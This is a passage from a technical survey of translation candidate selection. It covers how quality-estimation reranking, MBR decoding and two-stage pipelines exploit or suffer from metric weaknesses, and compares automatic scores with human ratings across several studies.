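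0.90p + 0.70(1 − p) > 0.80(1 − p) + 0.70p

which is true whenever p is above one third.

Müller and Sennrich expected MBR decoding to avoid copies and hallucinations only if these were uncommon in the pool. They found that it overused common words and underused rare ones, though less than beam search did. Individual samples had roughly the right word frequencies, so the selection rule must have caused some of this bias. Their utility functions measured overlap in wording, and a rare word appears in few of the other samples, so it adds little to a candidate's score even when it is correct.

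A utility that takes the source as input could in principle give less weight to a pseudo-reference that contradicts the source. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) tested how recent metrics respond to bad references in *REBEAL*. They took 705 English segments with human-edited reference translations into German, Chinese and Korean, planted errors in the references, and scored the same translation against the clean and damaged versions.

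Reversing the meaning of the reference, for instance by adding "not", lowered the translation's score by 0.073 on xCOMET-XXL, a large recent version of COMET with a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the reference with a neighbouring sentence lowered it by 0.463. On MetricX-24, the drops were 1.16 and 7.11 points out of 25. On both metrics, reversing the meaning lowered the score only about a sixth as much as replacing the sentence.

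The small drop could mean that these metrics rely on the source when the reference contradicts it, or that they are insensitive to negation, and the test doesn't show which. Reliance on the source would help a correct candidate in a mostly wrong pool, while insensitivity to negation would leave the choice to small differences in wording.

Kim and colleagues also tested errors made by human translators. They scored one human translation against another as the reference, keeping only segments where the scored translation had no marked errors. These translations averaged 0.961 on xCOMET when the reference was also clean and 0.910 when it was flawed. But their scores on CometKiwi, which doesn't use the reference, fell at least as much, from 0.963 to 0.895. The sentences with flawed references were probably just harder, so this comparison gives no evidence that the flaws themselves lowered the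 xCOMET scores. However, each translation had only one reference, so the test doesn't cover cases where a generator repeats the same error across most of a pool.

### Texts that score well against any reference

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found texts that BLEURT scores highly even when they are unrelated to the reference. To test metrics for weaknesses, they trained translation models to score well on each one. For each source sentence, the model produced 12 candidates by beam search, the metric scored them against a human reference, and training made high-scoring candidates more probable.

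With BLEURT as the metric, the English–German model's BLEURT score rose by 15%, but its BLEU score fell to about zero. The model had learned to translate many different sentences into nearly the same German text about a hotel's good location and helpful staff. The two most common versions of this text made up 1,075 of the 3,003 translations in the test set.

| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel text |
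|---|---|
| "123" | 0.869 |
| "a" | 0.897 |
| "May the sunshine always be with you." | 0.834 |

In the simplified model of MBR decoding, this text has a very large bias b. If these three references are typical, its average score against any set of pseudo-references would be between 0.83 and 0.90, and MBR decoding would choose it unless a real translation had a higher average.

The hotel text, like the hub text for COMET, is dangerous mainly when someone can add candidates to the pool or has trained the generator on the same metric, as Yan and colleagues did.

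The fault also depended on the language. Training on BLEURT caused a similar collapse for English–Chinese but was stable in all three directions into English. The German–English model collapsed when trained on BARTScore, which is based on the probability a language model assigns to a text. Its most common outputs were "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel text to the translation model's training data, which contains many similar hotel reviews. This explains why the model could easily produce such a text, but not why BLEURT overrates it. They suggest that BLEURT's training data, which came partly from the same kind of source, may have been similarly imbalanced.

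Combining metrics prevented the collapse. When Yan and colleagues trained the English–German model on BLEURT together with either COMET or BERTScore, almost every translation in the test set was distinct. With COMET as the second metric, scores on COMET and on UniTE, another learned metric, also rose by about 14.5%. The same combination might help in MBR decoding, since a text would have to exploit both metrics to win. But combining metrics can't remove a fault they share, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find such faults either. They had no human ratings of the improved translations.

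Metrics can also underrate good candidates. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, searched for small changes to German–English translations that lowered a metric's score by more than one standard deviation while keeping the text fluent. A method that replaces, inserts or merges words succeeded for more than 98% of translations scored by BLEURT, but only about 21% of those scored by COMET. Deleting words succeeded for about 51% with COMET.

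Some of these changes make a translation worse, so Huang and Baldwin collected human ratings for 2,800 pairs of original and altered translations. In 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, test year and attack they compared, the metric's score fell significantly more than the human ratings did. In one example, changing "just a large pot" to "just a large casserole" lowered the COMET score by 2.4 standard deviations and the human rating by 1.0.

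Averaging over pseudo-references would reduce this problem if some of them also contained "casserole". If they all contained "pot" instead, the penalty would apply in every comparison and could make a good translation lose.

### Wrong numbers and names

MBR decoding can also choose a candidate with an error that most of the pool doesn't share. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used MBR decoding to look for faults in COMET (*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*). They translated about 1,000 news sentences in each direction between English and German. For each sentence, they used 100 ancestral samples as both candidates and pseudo-references.

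Amrhein and Sennrich found several cases in which MBR decoding with COMET chose a translation with a wrong number or name, although most of the samples had the right one. In one case, the German source sentence says that a musician called Green left his band in 1970, but the chosen translation says 1980. MBR decoding with chrF++, a version of chrF that also compares whole words, chose a translation with the right year.

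To measure this across the test set, they compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and people's names with those in a human translation. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of items in the translation that are correct with the share of expected items it contains. A perfect match scores 100.

| Method | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
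|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (2021) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

The automatic check wrongly flags some correct numbers, such as when "15" becomes "fifteen", so Amrhein and Sennrich checked the flagged numbers by hand. These false alarms made up about 3% of all numbers with each utility. Real errors made up 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version.

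Part of the gap between MBR decoding and beam search comes from the candidates, since ancestral samples contain more errors than beam search outputs. But all the MBR results used the same sampling method, so the differences between them come from the utility function.

In a second experiment, Amrhein and Sennrich measured how much each kind of error lowers a translation's MBR score. They made one change to a human translation and scored the result with the 2020 version of COMET against the same 100 samples.

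| Change to the human translation | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| One digit replaced in a number | −0.024 | −0.011 |
| A whole number replaced | −0.064 | −0.040 |
| A whole name replaced | −0.122 | −0.103 |
| One letter replaced in a noun | −0.270 | −0.180 |
| A whole noun replaced | −0.320 | −0.347 |
| Unrelated sentence instead | −1.277 | −1.560 |

A spelling mistake in a noun lowered the COMET score more than four times as much as a completely different number did. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, which is also more than the drop from a wrong number. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore win just because COMET scores the rest of its wording higher.

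This may explain why an earlier test made COMET look more reliable. In the 2021 WMT metrics evaluation, COMET mostly scored a correct human translation higher than one with swapped numbers. MBR candidates usually differ in several ways at once, so a slight increase in score from the correct number isn't enough.

The pseudo-references were only partly responsible for the small penalty on changed numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the experiment using two human translations as references and making the changes to beam search outputs. The average drop in score from changing a number rose from 0.037 to 0.068, but changing a noun still lowered the score far more, by 0.360.

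They also tried to fix COMET by adding about 61,000 artificial examples with altered numbers or names to its roughly 640,000 training examples. With the largest penalty for these errors, the English–German F1 score rose from 54.2 to 60.5 for names and from 89.1 to 90.2 for numbers. All four F1 scores improved, but each remained below the score for the better of the two overlap metrics. The retrained versions agreed with human ratings of whole systems about as well as the original did, so this standard test would have revealed neither the fault nor the improvement.

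Those versions of COMET are now old, but Kim and colleagues report that newer metrics are still weak on names. When they replaced names in the references, the same translation scored higher against the altered reference than against the original in 27% of segments with xCOMET and 23% with MetricX-24. With the fewest names replaced, the figures were 38% and 30%.

But these figures may exaggerate the weakness, because the altered references may have been closer to the translations in ways other than the names. The translations' chrF scores rose by 43 points on average with the altered references, far more than a few different names could explain. In one published example, the altered reference also differs from the original in the rest of its wording.

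The same study found that references in the wrong language lowered the MetricX-24 score by only 0.78 points, compared with 7.11 for an unrelated sentence in the right language. xCOMET's penalty was small for short texts and much larger for long ones. If a metric hardly penalizes a difference in language, agreement with samples in the right language gives little protection against an output in the wrong language.

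### Gains that are specific to one metric

MBR decoding may exploit many small faults that nobody has identified. The English–German experiment by Soetedjo and colleagues, described earlier, shows signs of this. The table gives more of its results with 256 pseudo-references, measured as changes from output chosen without MBR decoding.

| Utility | Change in its own score | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET | Change in CometKiwi |
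|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.9 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| chrF | +2.0 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| BERTScore | +1.9 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| BLEURT | +7.4 | −1.4 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| COMET | +8.0 | −0.5 | +8.0 | +4.9 |

Each utility raised its own score more than any other. With COMET as the utility, BLEU fell by 0.5 points, while all the other metrics rose.

Soetedjo and colleagues found a similar pattern in two variants of MBR decoding. One variant weights the comparisons by the generator's probabilities. When it used COMET as its utility, it raised COMET by 8.0 points and lowered BLEU by 0.8. The other variant saves time by estimating part of the table of pairwise scores. When it used BLEURT as its utility, it raised BLEURT by 6.9 points and lowered BLEU by 1.4.

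More pseudo-references reduced the loss but didn't remove it. With COMET as the utility and the same 256 candidates, BLEU fell by 1.3 points with four pseudo-references, 0.7 with 32 and 0.5 with 256. We'd expect this if averaging removes the errors that vary between comparisons and leaves the others.

The repair that Soetedjo and colleagues propose, SVD-MBR, changes the table of pairwise scores before averaging. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the table M as a sum of simple patterns:

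M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern has a number for every candidate (in u) and every pseudo-reference (in v). Its value in each cell is the product of those two numbers and σ, the pattern's strength. The patterns are ordered from strongest to weakest. SVD-MBR keeps only the first one, two or three and averages the resulting scores as usual. This low-rank approximation assumes that the strong patterns reflect real agreement and the weak ones are mostly noise. The first pattern accounts for 76.5% of the variation in the table with COMET, compared with 48.4% with BLEU.

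To test the repair, Soetedjo and colleagues scaled the scores on each of the five metrics not used as the utility, so that one unit is the standard deviation across the methods compared, and then averaged them. The table shows the change from standard MBR decoding, with an asterisk for statistically significant improvements.

| Utility | One pattern kept | Two kept | Three kept |
|---|---|---|---|
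| BLEURT | +0.210* | +0.124* | +0.063 |
| BERTScore | +0.086* | +0.039* | +0.060* |
| COMET | +0.010 | +0.032 | −0.003 |
| chrF | −0.116 | +0.060* | +0.014 |
| BLEU | −0.085 | −0.119 | −0.042 |

The repair clearly helped when BLEURT was the utility. Keeping one pattern recovered 0.56 of the 1.4 BLEU points lost and lowered the BLEURT score by 1.0. The repair made little difference with COMET and didn't help with BLEU. In one example with BLEU, the repair replaced a sound translation of a question about paying "duties or customs" with one about paying "duties or duties".

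The gains are small partly because the method usually returns the same translation as before. With BLEURT and one pattern, the average of the other metrics improved for 327 sentences, worsened for 235 and stayed the same for 1,475.

SVD-MBR probably wouldn't stop a text like the one about the hotel. If a metric overrates a candidate by the same amount in every comparison, that bias is a simple pattern that a low-rank approximation can easily keep. SVD-MBR is better suited to errors that vary between comparisons, but averaging over 256 pseudo-references already removes most of those.

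### What a gap between metrics shows

When the utility's score rises much more than the other scores, the utility is probably overrating the selected translations, but they may still be better than before. In the earlier model of reranking, half of the winner's score was error and half was a real gain in quality. A second, equally accurate metric with independent errors would show only the real gain, so the gap between the two metrics would be large even though quality had improved.

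A lower score on another metric doesn't prove that the translations are worse either. In the 2021 comparison with beam search, MBR decoding with BLEURT lowered BLEU by almost nine points, but professional translators preferred its output. A loss of 0.5 BLEU points is therefore weak evidence that translations selected with COMET are worse, and Soetedjo and colleagues had no human ratings to show whether they were.

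Gains on other learned metrics can mislead in the opposite direction, because of metric interference. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) compares changes in COMET and chrF across several versions of a translation model and reports that MBR decoding distorts the usual relationship between the selection metric and metrics correlated with it. The 4.9-point rise in CometKiwi when COMET was the utility may therefore be partly due to errors the two metrics share.

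Amrhein and Sennrich counted errors in numbers by checking them directly against the source, so their result doesn't depend on whether COMET or BLEU measures quality better. But such a count covers only the kinds of error that someone has thought to look for.

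## Filtering by quality estimation and then applying minimum Bayes risk

QE reranking and MBR decoding tend to fail on different candidates, so a two-stage pipeline uses both. A QE metric first shortens the list of candidates, and MBR decoding then chooses from the shortlist.

### The algorithm and its cost

For a source sentence x, the pipeline has three steps.

1. Sample N candidates from the generator.
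2. Score each candidate with the QE metric and keep the M best. Call this shortlist K.
3. Compare the shortlisted candidates with one another and return the one with the highest average utility:

ŷ = argmax (1/M) Σ u(y, r), for y in K

where the sum runs over every r in K. The QE scores have no influence after step 2, so a candidate that barely made the shortlist can beat the one at the top of it.

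Filtering N candidates takes N QE calls, and applying MBR to the M candidates kept takes M² utility calls. Keeping 32 of 128 candidates therefore takes 128 QE calls and 1,024 utility calls, compared with 16,384 utility calls for full MBR decoding.

How much time filtering saves depends on the generator and the utility. In Chen and colleagues' tests with large language models, MBR scoring with COMET took 1.40 of the 54.92 seconds per segment, so a filter would have saved very little. Filtering saves more time with larger metrics such as MetricX, which they left out because running it on so many pairs would have taken too much computation. With a utility that is fast to compute, the main reason to filter is that it changes which translation is chosen.

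### What each step removes and lets through

If M is 1, the pipeline is QE reranking. If M equals N, the filter removes nothing and the pipeline is ordinary MBR decoding. Values in between combine the strengths and weaknesses of the two rules, as the shop examples in earlier sections show.

In the first example, the unrelated sentence D has the best QE score, followed by the sound translations A, B and C. A shortlist of two contains D and A. Each scores 0.25 against the other, so they tie and the choice between them is arbitrary. A shortlist of three adds B. A and B score 0.90 against each other, so each averages 0.575, and D loses with an average of 0.25.

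In the second example, P, Q and R wrongly say that the shop closes at nine, and only A correctly says that it opens then. A has the best QE score, so a short list helps. If two candidates are kept, A and P tie. If three are kept, P and Q both beat A because each raises the other's MBR score.

| Candidates kept | One unrelated sentence in the pool | Most of the pool has the wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
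| 1 (QE reranking) | wrong | right |
| 2 | tie | tie |
| 3 | right | wrong |
| 4 (MBR decoding) | right | wrong |

No value of M works for both examples, but more values can work with a larger pool. Suppose that 128 candidates include three copies of an unrelated text, 50 correct translations and 75 translations with the wrong verb. The QE metric mistakenly puts the unrelated text at the top but otherwise ranks the correct translations above the wrong ones. If the MBR step chooses from the largest group of similar candidates, the pipeline returns a correct translation for any M from 7 to 102. QE reranking would return the unrelated text, and full MBR decoding would return a translation with the wrong verb. A real QE metric wouldn't sort the candidates so neatly, so the range would be narrower.

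A strict filter is risky because candidates that the QE metric overrates take up a larger share of a shorter list. The three unrelated texts are 2% of the pool, but 9% of a shortlist of 32, 38% of one of eight and 75% of one of four. Kanojia and colleagues' shortlists of three carried the same risk from translations in the wrong language.

A QE metric doesn't have to be as accurate to produce a good shortlist as it does to identify the best candidate. In the earlier model, where quality and error vary equally, the highest-scoring of 128 candidates has an expected error of about 1.8, while the top 32 have an average error of only about 0.9. If the utility's errors are unrelated to those of the QE metric, the MBR step doesn't favour the candidates that the QE metric overrated most. But the shortlist's average quality is also only about 0.9, so the MBR step has to choose well.

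Tomani and colleagues' experiment with a model that labelled its own translations fits this account. Translations got worse when the labels were used to pick the final output, but improved when they were used only to shortlist candidates for MBR decoding. The improvement may have come mostly from the MBR step, but the weak labels didn't prevent it.

Neither step removes an error that both metrics miss. CometKiwi often misses a wrong date, and COMET penalizes a wrong number only slightly, so a pipeline built from these two could return such an error at any value of M. Choosing a QE metric and a utility from different families should make them less likely to miss the same errors, though they are often still trained on the same human ratings.

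### Comparing the shortlist with the whole pool

The filter normally determines both which candidates can win and which samples serve as pseudo-references. The pipeline can instead keep M candidates but score each of them against all N samples, which takes M × N utility calls. With 32 of 128 kept, that is 4,096 calls, four times as many as when both sets are filtered but a quarter as many as in full MBR decoding.

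This version protects better against an overrated text. In the first shop example, A averages 0.667 against the whole pool and D averages 0.25, so A wins even when the shortlist contains only those two. Overrated candidates can still fill places on the shortlist, but their inflated scores don't increase their share of the pseudo-references.

Comparing candidates against the whole pool protects less well against a common mistake. In the second shop example, P averages 0.827 against the whole pool and A averages 0.700, so P wins as soon as the shortlist has two places, whereas comparing only the shortlisted candidates would give a tie. In the pool of 128, the 75 translations with the wrong verb would all count as pseudo-references, even if the filter had removed them all as candidates. A shortlist without any wrong candidates would still give the right result, but one with a few might not.

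The choice therefore depends on whether the QE metric or the generator is more reliable. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* argues for using only the shortlist, on the grounds that a smaller set of better translations can give a more accurate estimate of utility. That holds if the QE metric is good at finding better translations. Neither that paper nor Kovacs and colleagues test the alternative, since both compare the shortlisted candidates only with one another.

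### Human ratings on four datasets

*Quality-Aware Decoding* compared QE reranking, MBR decoding and the two-stage pipeline with beam search on four datasets. Two were for news translation from English into German and Russian, and used large models trained on more than 20 million sentence pairs and 100 million artificial ones. The other two came from a smaller collection, with just over 200,000 sentence pairs each for German and French, and used small models. The large models produced candidates by nucleus sampling and the small ones by beam search.

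The researchers tested two kinds of reranking. The simple kind used COMET-QE alone. The other, which they call a tuned reranker, returns

ŷ = argmax Σₖ wₖ fₖ(y)

where the features f are the scores of four QE metrics (COMET-QE, TransQuest, MBART-QE and OpenKiwi) and the log-probability that the translation model gives to the candidate. The weights w come from a search for the values that give the best COMET score on a separate set of sentences with human translations. Once the weights are fixed, the reranker needs no references.

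MBR decoding used COMET as its utility. The two-stage pipeline filtered candidates with the tuned reranker and then applied the same MBR decoding. The paper doesn't report how many candidates the filter kept.

Professional translators rated translations of 300 sentences per dataset from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (perfect). They saw all the translations of a sentence side by side in random order. Asterisks mark ratings significantly higher than beam search's.

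| Method | News, German | News, Russian | Small model, German | Small model, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 4.51 | 4.07 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| COMET-QE reranking | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranker | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| MBR decoding | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Two-stage pipeline | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |

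Reranking with COMET-QE alone received lower human ratings than beam search on all four datasets, although the difference was tiny for German with the small model. Its COMET scores were higher than beam search's every time. For Russian, reranking raised the COMET score from 0.536 to 0.621 while the human rating fell from 3.62 to 3.25.

Reranking did worse than beam search in Freitag and colleagues' 2021 comparison, possibly because the candidate pool was poor. Here the candidates came from nucleus sampling and beam search, which exclude most bad text, but selecting by COMET-QE still gave worse translations than beam search.

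Linguists and translators then marked errors in the news translations, using a version of MQM in which a perfect score is 100 and a critical error counts twice as much as a major one.

| Method | German, MQM | Russian, MQM | Russian, major errors | Russian, critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 97.04 | 99.30 | 11 | 0 |
| Beam search | 95.66 | 79.78 | 239 | 49 |
| COMET-QE reranking | 93.47 | 76.25 | 254 | 80 |
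| Tuned reranker | 96.20 | 85.97* | 141 | 45 |
| MBR decoding | 94.38 | 83.65 | 182 | 40 |
| Two-stage pipeline | 95.44 | 86.78* | 134 | 45 |

For Russian, the two-stage pipeline scored 7 points higher than beam search. Both the pipeline and the tuned reranker were significantly better than beam search and made about half as many errors in word choice. COMET-QE reranking raised the number of critical errors from 49 to 80. MBR decoding had the fewest, at 40, as we'd expect if agreement removes the worst outliers, but other systems were close, with 45 and 49.

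For German, only the tuned reranker scored above beam search, though not significantly. The two-stage pipeline scored slightly below beam search, at 95.44 against 95.66. The reranker and the pipeline both used the wrong level of formality less often than beam search but chose the wrong word more often. The large German model already translated well with beam search, so any selection rule had less room to improve on it.

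### Several scorers instead of one

The tuned reranker shows that a rule can choose well without references at translation time. It scored higher than MBR decoding on MQM in both languages. On the five-point scale, it scored higher on two datasets, the same on one and 0.01 lower on the other.

It also used the same 200 candidates as COMET-QE reranking, and COMET-QE was one of its features. So neither a poor pool of candidates nor the lack of a reference can explain why COMET-QE failed when used alone. The main weakness was probably that the choice depended on one metric, with nothing to offset its errors.

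The tuned reranker had three such checks. First, a candidate that exploits an error in COMET-QE gains nothing from the other three QE metrics unless they share that error. Second, the reranker also uses the translation model's log-probability, which is usually very low for an unrelated sentence. Third, tuning can lower the weight of a metric whose high scores don't lead to good translations on the sentences with references. These references also constrain the reranker's choices, although it uses them only during tuning.

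The experiment doesn't show how much each check contributed. The human raters didn't rate a reranker that combined the four metrics without the log-probability or with equal weights, or one that used any single QE metric other than COMET-QE. For German news, the four single-metric rerankers had BLEU scores between 29.8 and 32.9, compared with 34.3 for the tuned reranker and 36.0 for beam search. These scores are weak evidence that COMET-QE wasn't unusually bad.

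The comparison with MBR decoding also needs some caution because the candidate pools were unequal. Both rerankers chose from 200 candidates, while MBR decoding chose from only 50 to limit the number of comparisons. The researchers estimate that tuned reranking of 100 candidates takes about as long as MBR decoding with 50, so the tuned reranker had about twice as many candidates as equal computing time would have allowed. MBR decoding might have matched the tuned reranker with a larger pool.

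Adding MBR decoding after the tuned reranker made little consistent difference, raising three of the six human scores in the two tables and lowering the other three. Most of the pipeline's advantage over beam search therefore seems to come from its filter. The raters didn't see a pipeline that filtered with COMET-QE alone, so the human scores don't show whether MBR decoding can make up for a shortlist chosen by a single weak metric.

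For German news, the two-stage pipeline had the highest COMET score (0.642), followed by MBR decoding (0.636), the tuned reranker (0.628) and beam search (0.580), but the human raters put the tuned reranker first and MBR decoding just below beam search. The two methods with the highest COMET scores both used COMET as the utility, so metric interference probably inflated their scores.

### Tightening the filter

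To measure the effect of a shorter shortlist, Kovacs and colleagues filtered their 128 Gemini candidates per source with MetricX-QE, then applied MBR decoding with XCOMET-XXL to the candidates that remained. The table shows averages over 14 language pairs. The scores in the XCOMET-XXL and BLEURT columns compare the chosen translation with a human reference.

| Candidates kept | Utility calls | MetricX-QE (filter, lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL (utility) | BLEURT (not used) |
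|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (MBR decoding) | 16,384 | 0.868 | 89.9 | 76.6 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 0.690 | 89.8 | 76.9 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 0.593 | 89.5 | 76.9 |
| 16 | 256 | 0.517 | 89.1 | 76.9 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.459 | 88.4 | 76.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.411 | 87.5 | 76.4 |
| 1 (QE reranking) | 0 | 0.349 | 84.4 | 75.6 |
| Greedy decoding | – | 1.16 | 82.3 | 77.3 |

As M falls, the selected outputs score steadily lower on the utility and higher on the filter. The trade-off is favourable at first. Keeping 32 candidates preserves about 95% of full MBR decoding's XCOMET-XXL gain over greedy decoding and achieves 70% of reranking's MetricX-QE gain. With only four candidates, the figures are 68% and 92%.

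But these two metrics also chose the translations, so the gains may come partly from exploiting them. On BLEURT, which played no part in selection, shortlists of 16 to 64 scored slightly better than either full MBR decoding or QE reranking, but all of these settings scored below greedy decoding. The table therefore gives some reason to prefer a moderate filter to either extreme, but not to conclude that any of the settings improved the translations. Human ratings are a better test of that, though Kovacs and colleagues collected them only for pipelines that kept 32 candidates.

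The choice of filter also affects how much the utility score falls. When Kovacs and colleagues ran the same pipeline with CometKiwi-23-XXL as the filter, reducing the candidates from 64 to four lowered XCOMET-XXL by 1.5 points, compared with 2.3 points with MetricX-QE. CometKiwi and XCOMET belong to the same family and tend to score the same translations highly. The smaller drop could mean that CometKiwi-23-XXL measures quality more accurately, or that it shares more of XCOMET's errors, in which case it would be a weaker check on the utility.

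When a filter keeps only a few candidates, combining several QE metrics seems to reduce the loss in quality. Two of the pipelines applied MBR decoding with a group of metrics not based on word or character overlap. The first filtered candidates with MetricX-QE, plus an extra metric for African languages. The second added three versions of CometKiwi to the filter. Both pipelines scored 55.9 on chrF when they kept 64 candidates. With four, the first fell to 51.5 and the second to 53.9.

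Since neither pipeline used chrF, the smaller fall suggests that the broader filter was less likely to select unusual wording. The tuned reranker's success is consistent with this, but the second pipeline also used more metrics in its MBR step, so the filter may not be the only cause.

### How many candidates to sample

A larger pool makes the filter stricter if M stays the same. A shortlist of 32 is the top 25% of a pool of 128, but only the top 3% of a pool of 1,024. The pipeline then behaves more like QE reranking, with more chances for an overrated candidate to reach the shortlist. To keep the top 25% of 1,024 candidates, M would have to be 256, and the MBR step would take 65,536 utility calls.

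Two studies from 2026 looked at how many candidates each rule needs, though neither tested a two-stage pipeline. Chen and colleagues' method, QUIT, stops sampling when the best score has varied by no more than 0.001 over the last 64 candidates. With a limit of 512, it stopped after an average of 129 candidates for QE reranking and 252 for MBR decoding. QE reranking stopped earlier partly because a new candidate can't change the others' QE scores, so the best score stays the same until a new candidate beats it. In MBR decoding, every new candidate is also a new pseudo-reference, which shifts all the scores slightly.

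On the 2024 test set, reranking all 512 candidates also scored 0.8 to 0.9 chrF++ points lower than stopping early for each of the three translation models. With MBR decoding, the difference was at most 0.05 points. The drop with reranking is another reason to limit the size of the pool when a QE metric does the filtering, though it doesn't prove that the translations were worse.

Garcia Gilabert and colleagues tried to predict the right pool size before sampling. The best predictor was the translation model's uncertainty about each next token during greedy decoding. For MBR decoding, its rank correlation with the total gain from a large pool was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, but its correlation with the number of candidates needed to reach 95% of that gain was at most 0.23. For reranking, the correlations were 0.35 to 0.43 with the total gain and at most 0.08 with the number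 of candidates. This uncertainty can therefore roughly predict which sentences will benefit from more candidates, but not how many they need. Metric interference may have inflated the MBR figures.

It therefore makes sense to start with a small pool and add to it, which takes little extra computation in a two-stage pipeline. Suppose a pool grows from 128 candidates to 256 and the pipeline shortlists 32 each time. On average, half of the new shortlist will come from the added candidates. The pipeline needs 128 more QE calls, plus about 768 more utility calls to compare the new entries on the shortlist with each other and with the 16 that remain. Full MBR decoding would need 49,152 more utility calls.

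## Human and automatic verdicts with a strong translation model

Most of the human evaluations described so far tested selection rules on models whose ordinary output was worse than human translation. Kovacs and colleagues tested them on Gemini 1.0 Pro, whose greedy output got better human scores than the human translations in five of six language pairs. QE reranking and MBR decoding with a single metric generally did not improve on that output in human evaluation, although several automatic metrics showed clear gains.

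### Human ratings in six language pairs

Kovacs and colleagues drew the 128 candidates per segment by epsilon sampling, with five example translations in each prompt. People rated six sets of 400 segments. The Chinese–English and English–German sets came from WMT's 2023 test sets, and raters saw those segments in the context of the document. The other sets came from FLORES-200, a multilingual test set, and raters saw each segment on its own.

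One rater marked the MQM errors in all translations of a given segment, so an unusually strict rater affected every method equally. No second rater checked the decisions. Scores run from 0 to 25, and lower is better. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant difference from greedy decoding, whether better or worse.

| Method | Chinese–English | English–German | English–Swahili | English–Hausa | English–Hindi | English–Malayalam | All |
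|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 2.56 | 2.22 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.74 | 1.52 |
| Human translation | 2.42 | 2.52 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.50* | 1.94 | 1.80* |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 3.05 | 2.32 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 2.60* | 1.77* |
| MBR with MetricX | 3.15* | 2.38 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 1.59 |
| Two-stage, MetricX only | 2.81 | 2.13 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.84 | 1.53 |
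| Two-stage, several metrics | 2.55 | 1.69* | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.70* | 1.39* | 1.27* |

Reranking was significantly worse than greedy decoding for English–Malayalam, and MBR decoding was significantly worse for Chinese–English. The raters also assessed outputs chosen by six other single metrics, each in two language pairs. Across all 24 comparisons between a single-metric method and greedy decoding, the method was significantly worse in six and significantly better in none. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 24.

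Both pipelines keep 32 of the 128 candidates. The first uses MetricX-QE as the filter and MetricX as the utility, and it scored almost the same overall as greedy decoding. The second combines MetricX with COMET-22, BLEURT, YiSi and, where they apply, metrics built for African or Indian languages. It made significantly fewer errors overall than greedy decoding. An ensemble that ranked all 128 candidates on a similar group of metrics and returned the one with the best average rank also scored 1.27.

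The two pipelines' filters differ only for Swahili and Hausa, where the second adds another QE metric. For the other four language pairs, both pipelines chose from the same 32 candidates, so the second pipeline's better results came entirely from its MBR step. The Malayalam scores also show that a QE metric can be a useful filter even when its top choices are poor. MetricX-QE's top choices scored 2.60, while the second pipeline's choices from MetricX-QE's shortlists scored 1.39.

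### Which errors increased

The raters divided the errors into accuracy, fluency and other errors, which include style, terminology and local conventions.

| Method | Accuracy | Fluency | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two-stage, MetricX only | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Two-stage, several metrics | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

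Kovacs and colleagues conclude that selection with a single metric tends to make translations more fluent in high-resource languages but less accurate. The Chinese–English results fit this well, since MBR decoding with MetricX reduced fluency errors from 0.42 to 0.28 and raised accuracy errors from 1.72 to 2.57. Across all six pairs, though, fluency hardly changed or got slightly worse, and the improvement was in the "other" category. With MetricX as the utility, errors in that category fell by 0.13 while accuracy errors rose by 0.18.

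### The seller's reply

One Chinese–English example shows how a translation with an accuracy error can be chosen. A customer has phoned a seller to ask whether an order has shipped. The next sentence means "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." It doesn't state what hasn't happened, but the customer's question makes clear that the order hasn't shipped.

MBR decoding returned a translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet" with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL as the utility. The table shows the scores of five translations. The MetricX, XCOMET-XXL and COMET-22 scores in it use a human reference. Lower scores are better for MQM and both versions of MetricX.

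| Chosen by | Status of the order | MQM | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | MetricX-QE | CometKiwi-23-XXL | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | "not yet" | 1 | 0.659 | 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| MBR with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL | not in stock | 11 | 0.259 | 1.000 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | not shipped | 0 | 0.438 | 0.997 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi-23-XXL | not ready | 0 | 0.264 | 0.998 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
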